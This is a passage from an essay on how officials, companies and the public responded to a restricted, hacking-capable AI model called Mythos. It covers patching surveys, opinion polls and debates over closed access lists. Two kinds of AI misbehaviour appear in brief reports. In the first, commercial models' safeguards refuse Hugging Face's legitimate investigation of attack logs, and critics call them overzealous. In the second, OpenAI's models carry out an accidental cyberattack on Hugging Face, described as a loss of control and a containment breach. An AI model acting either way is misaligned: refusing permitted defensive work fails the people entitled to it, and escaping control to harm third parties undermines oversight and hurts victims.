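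Alarm led officials to act, but without a plan. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* interprets the order's delay and softer language as signs of how much influence technology executives have over the White House. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) finds it hard to see a coherent strategy in the administration's measures. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* agrees with a remark that "no one cared about AI until Mythos", but calls the result an "ad hoc licensing regime".

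Governments are also an imperfect test of how people prepare for a model they cannot use, because some governments could use it. American officials had some access, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model. The European Commission spent weeks trying to get access too. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that on 1 June, 55 days after the announcement, the Commission confirmed it had reached an access agreement with Anthropic. European officials could read the 244-page system card from the first day, but evidently didn't think it was enough.

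### Companies outside Project Glasswing

Within two weeks of the announcement, 80 senior security practitioners published joint advice. They included Google's head of information security, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and Bruce Schneier. *Mythos* (2026), by the IT company OnX, condensed this advice into four questions for managers to answer before July, when the disclosure periods for the first flaws would begin to run out. The Center for Internet Security took a calmer view in *Mythos AI*, telling worried organisations that unknown flaws were nothing new, although there might be more of them than before.

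There is much less evidence that anyone followed the advice. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of more than 900 security staff and managers, published on 2 June, 9% of organisations fixed serious flaws in running software within a day, and 74% took between one and seven days (Alger, 2026, *Only 9% of Organizations Patch Critical Vulnerabilities in 24 Hours*). Of the organisations that took four to seven days, 97% had been breached through a known flaw, compared with 77% of those that took less than a day.

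These figures show how fast companies work, but not whether Mythos made them faster, because the survey has no comparable figures from before April. Cloud Security Alliance's *Over 80% of Organizations That Miss 24-Hour Patch Window Report Security Incidents* (2026) names the survey's sponsor as Miggo Security, which sells protection for running software. Miggo Security's *80 percent of organizations that miss the 24 hour patch window* highlights that 42% of respondents planned to spend more on such products. Those plans may be real, but nobody can tell how many predate the announcement.

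No study seems to have compared patching, hiring or security budgets at the same organisations before and after 7 April. Researchers could compare patching without a survey, because internet scans often reveal which version of a program a server is running.

The most direct account comes from another IT company, CBTS. In *Mythos one month later*, written in August, a CBTS employee reports that patches had surged since May and that Project Glasswing had given IT teams time to prepare. This is one firm's impression of its own clients, and the firm has services to sell. But it is plausible, and it suggests that an ordinary company can benefit from a restricted model without knowing much about it. A partner finds the flaw and issues a fix, and the company only needs enough staff to install it.

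Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it saw in the autumn, so many companies evidently had not adopted it. Lack of access to Mythos can't explain this. A warning can give such companies a reason to hurry, but not the staff and money they also need.

### The public

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania happened to survey Americans about AI shortly before the announcement and again two to three months after it. The second survey had 1,320 respondents, 1,241 of whom had also answered the first. The figures in the table come from the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

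| Share of US adults who | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard at least a moderate amount about AI | 78% | 76% |
| Thought the government had done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% |
| Expected AI to affect the US negatively over ten years | 42% | 39% |
| Opposed new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% |

Only the change in opinion about data centres is clearly larger than chance would explain. In those four months Anthropic announced Mythos, the president signed an order about models like it, and the government forced Fable 5 off the market, but people's general views of AI hardly changed. People can probably form an opinion more easily about a data centre, a large building that may be built near them, than about a model they can't see. Candidates were also arguing about data centres before the midterm elections.

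The survey did not ask about Mythos, and no poll seems to have asked people whether they know that AI companies use stronger models than the ones they sell. Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) has the nearest figure, from two weeks after Amodei's company made news around the world. It is a poor substitute because someone can know about a model without knowing who runs the company.

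Later polls found widespread worry about AI. In June, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked likely voters whether the government's review of the most capable models should be required or voluntary. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports that 65% chose required and 22% voluntary. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that view in October. We can't attribute these opinions to the announcement, because the institute gives no earlier figures for comparison, and by October people had also heard about the Hugging Face attack and about AI executives who wanted to slow down.

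### Using a model and reading about one

The case for public release assumes that using a model changes people more than reading about it does. Experiments so far provide little support for that assumption.

Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv hired more than 1,500 American workers for online tasks assigned by either a human manager or an algorithm. Some of the tasks involved reading about AI's effects on society. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public*, working for the algorithm affected people's performance but not their views on the use of AI in government, while factual information changed those views significantly. However, having an algorithm assign your work is very different from trying out a new model.

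Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, tested the effects of using AI more directly. In July 2023 they gave 1,041 British adults of working age three office tasks, such as improving an email about a dispute at work. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The people who used it became no more afraid for their jobs. They were less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity, and less likely to want the government to limit its use. But they became more supportive of progressive social policies, perhaps because they were thinking of other people's jobs.

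Public release may not alert people to danger, because a chatbot that helps with an email is reassuring and most people will never ask a model to do anything frightening. Using a model may give people more accurate expectations without making them more worried. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), researchers who worked with AI came to value it more for some purposes but found that it saved less time than they had expected.

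Surveys that only compare users with non-users give mixed results. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of non-users expected AI to affect the country negatively, against 29% of heavy users. Indeed Hiring Lab found that American users expected AI to replace more jobs than non-users did, by about five percentage points, but found no such difference in Japan. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that US workers put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20% on average, whether or not they used it at work. People choose whether to use AI, so these comparisons cannot show how using it affects them.

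People can also hold opinions about AI without preparing for it. In an experiment announced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults different forecasts of when AI would transform work, ranging from 2026 to 2060. Those who read the early dates became slightly more anxious. But they barely changed their views on when jobs would disappear or on policies such as retraining, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

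Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, surveyed 100,000 Danish workers and told some of them what experts thought ChatGPT could do in their jobs. Those workers changed their beliefs and intentions, but few changed what they did. Many said their employers restricted the tool or that they needed training first. A hospital technician who reads about Mythos may similarly be convinced of the danger but lack the authority to replace an old server.

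No experiment seems to have compared how well people prepare after using a frontier model with how well they prepare after only reading about it. A researcher could run one fairly cheaply by giving some small companies a two-page summary of a model's hacking abilities, letting others try the model on their own systems, giving a third group neither, and counting unpatched flaws in all three groups a month later.

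### Why people discount warnings

Companies can gain from alarm about their own products. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Anthropic Courted Trump* makes this case against Anthropic. In May the company published a policy paper that called Mythos a "wake-up call" and used it to argue for tighter export controls, laws against distillation, and faster government adoption of American AI, all of which would help Anthropic. The essay concludes that the dangerous model had become the centrepiece of a lobbying campaign.

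These facts are undisputed, but they don't settle whether the warning was true. A company that had built a dangerous model would probably also ask for export controls. Epoch AI's review in June supported part of what Anthropic had said about Mythos, and open models released in the autumn let outsiders test similar abilities. But in April, when a warning was most useful, a sceptic outside the chosen group could do little except judge Anthropic's motives.

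Sceptics also dismissed the Hugging Face attack as marketing. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, counted 81 uses of the word "marketing" in one online discussion of it. He replied that anyone who called the attack a stunt now had to believe that Hugging Face was part of the conspiracy. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, grants that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubts that the benefit would outweigh the damage of admitting it had lost control of them. These replies are stronger than anything Anthropic could say about Mythos in April, because in July the victim, Hugging Face, had its own evidence and spoke first.

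Most Americans distrust the people who issue these warnings. In September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But people can distrust AI leaders and still believe that AI is dangerous. In the same poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most people accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. However, people can't work out which server to replace from a general fear of AI.

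A weak public product can also lead people to dismiss a true warning. Some commentators feared that the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in 2025 had given officials such as David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, a false sense of security. Withholding the best models makes this mistake more likely, because people judge progress by what they can try. Someone who asks Fable 5 about hacking and gets an answer from the older Opus 4.8 may reasonably conclude that the stories about Mythos were exaggerated. A published report can correct this impression only if readers trust it over their own experience.

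### Who is left out

When Hugging Face began to investigate the attack in July, its staff sent the logs to leading commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code, so the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards cannot tell an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines, which helped it work out what had happened.

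GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models in hacking skill, but it was more useful for this job because Hugging Face could use it freely, while a better model refused to help. Hugging Face has an interest in telling this story, since its business depends on people sharing open models, but others have complained too. Willison thinks such restrictions may be making software less safe. Junade Ali, a cybersecurity expert, called the safeguards "overzealous" in the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026).

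Within days, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open security tools. Platformer regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort. The publication also points out that no company can cut off an attacker who runs an open model, so an open model as strong as Mythos might help hackers more than defenders. Such a model was still hypothetical in July but had arrived by September.

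Trusted-access programmes, which relax the safeguards for approved defenders, are supposed to solve this problem, but Hugging Face joined OpenAI's only after the attack. An organisation in the middle of a break-in can't wait for a company to process its application, so it has to know that the programme exists, expect to need it and apply in advance. Large firms with security departments are much more likely to do this than schools or small hospitals.

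Four employees of the American telecommunications company Comcast criticise these closed lists in a paper for Aspen Digital. No AI developer knows all the equipment that power stations, phone networks and factories use, so a private list will leave out whole parts of the infrastructure. Such a list can also distort competition. If one of two payment companies gets the model, it can fix its software first and advertise better security. The other company can't tell whether the developer considered it unimportant or didn't know anyone there.

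The paper proposes public rules for what it calls "Responsible Advanced Access". The rules would set out who may apply, what participants must do in return, the order in which they get the model, who coordinates them, and what happens to anyone who misuses it. The precedent is the coordinated disclosure of software flaws, which began in the late 1980s, when researchers who reported flaws often risked punishment and companies sometimes denied they existed. Comcast would probably qualify for access under such rules, so its employees aren't neutral, but small companies would also benefit from knowing them.

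Closed lists also give a few people power over who is safe. At first Anthropic alone decided who got Mythos, and then the White House asked it to stop adding names. The same administration had recently tried to punish Anthropic over a contract. An official who controls an unpublished list could reward friends and exclude critics without anyone outside being able to prove it.

The best argument for a short list is that every new member gives attackers another way to reach the model. Suppose each organisation has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of letting criminals use its access, perhaps through a stolen password, and that these chances are independent. With 50 members, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 5%. With 200 it is 18%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. The real risk may grow faster, because organisations that join later are likely to have weaker security. Such a leak is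 less serious than theft of the weights, because the developer can cut off a stolen account once it notices, but an attacker could do a lot of damage before then.

This is an argument against adding members, but a developer could still publish its criteria for choosing them and keep their names private, so that thieves wouldn't know whom to target. It could also choose members that protect many others. A security firm that looks after a thousand small hospitals, for example, adds only one member, and the hospitals don't have to read a system card themselves.
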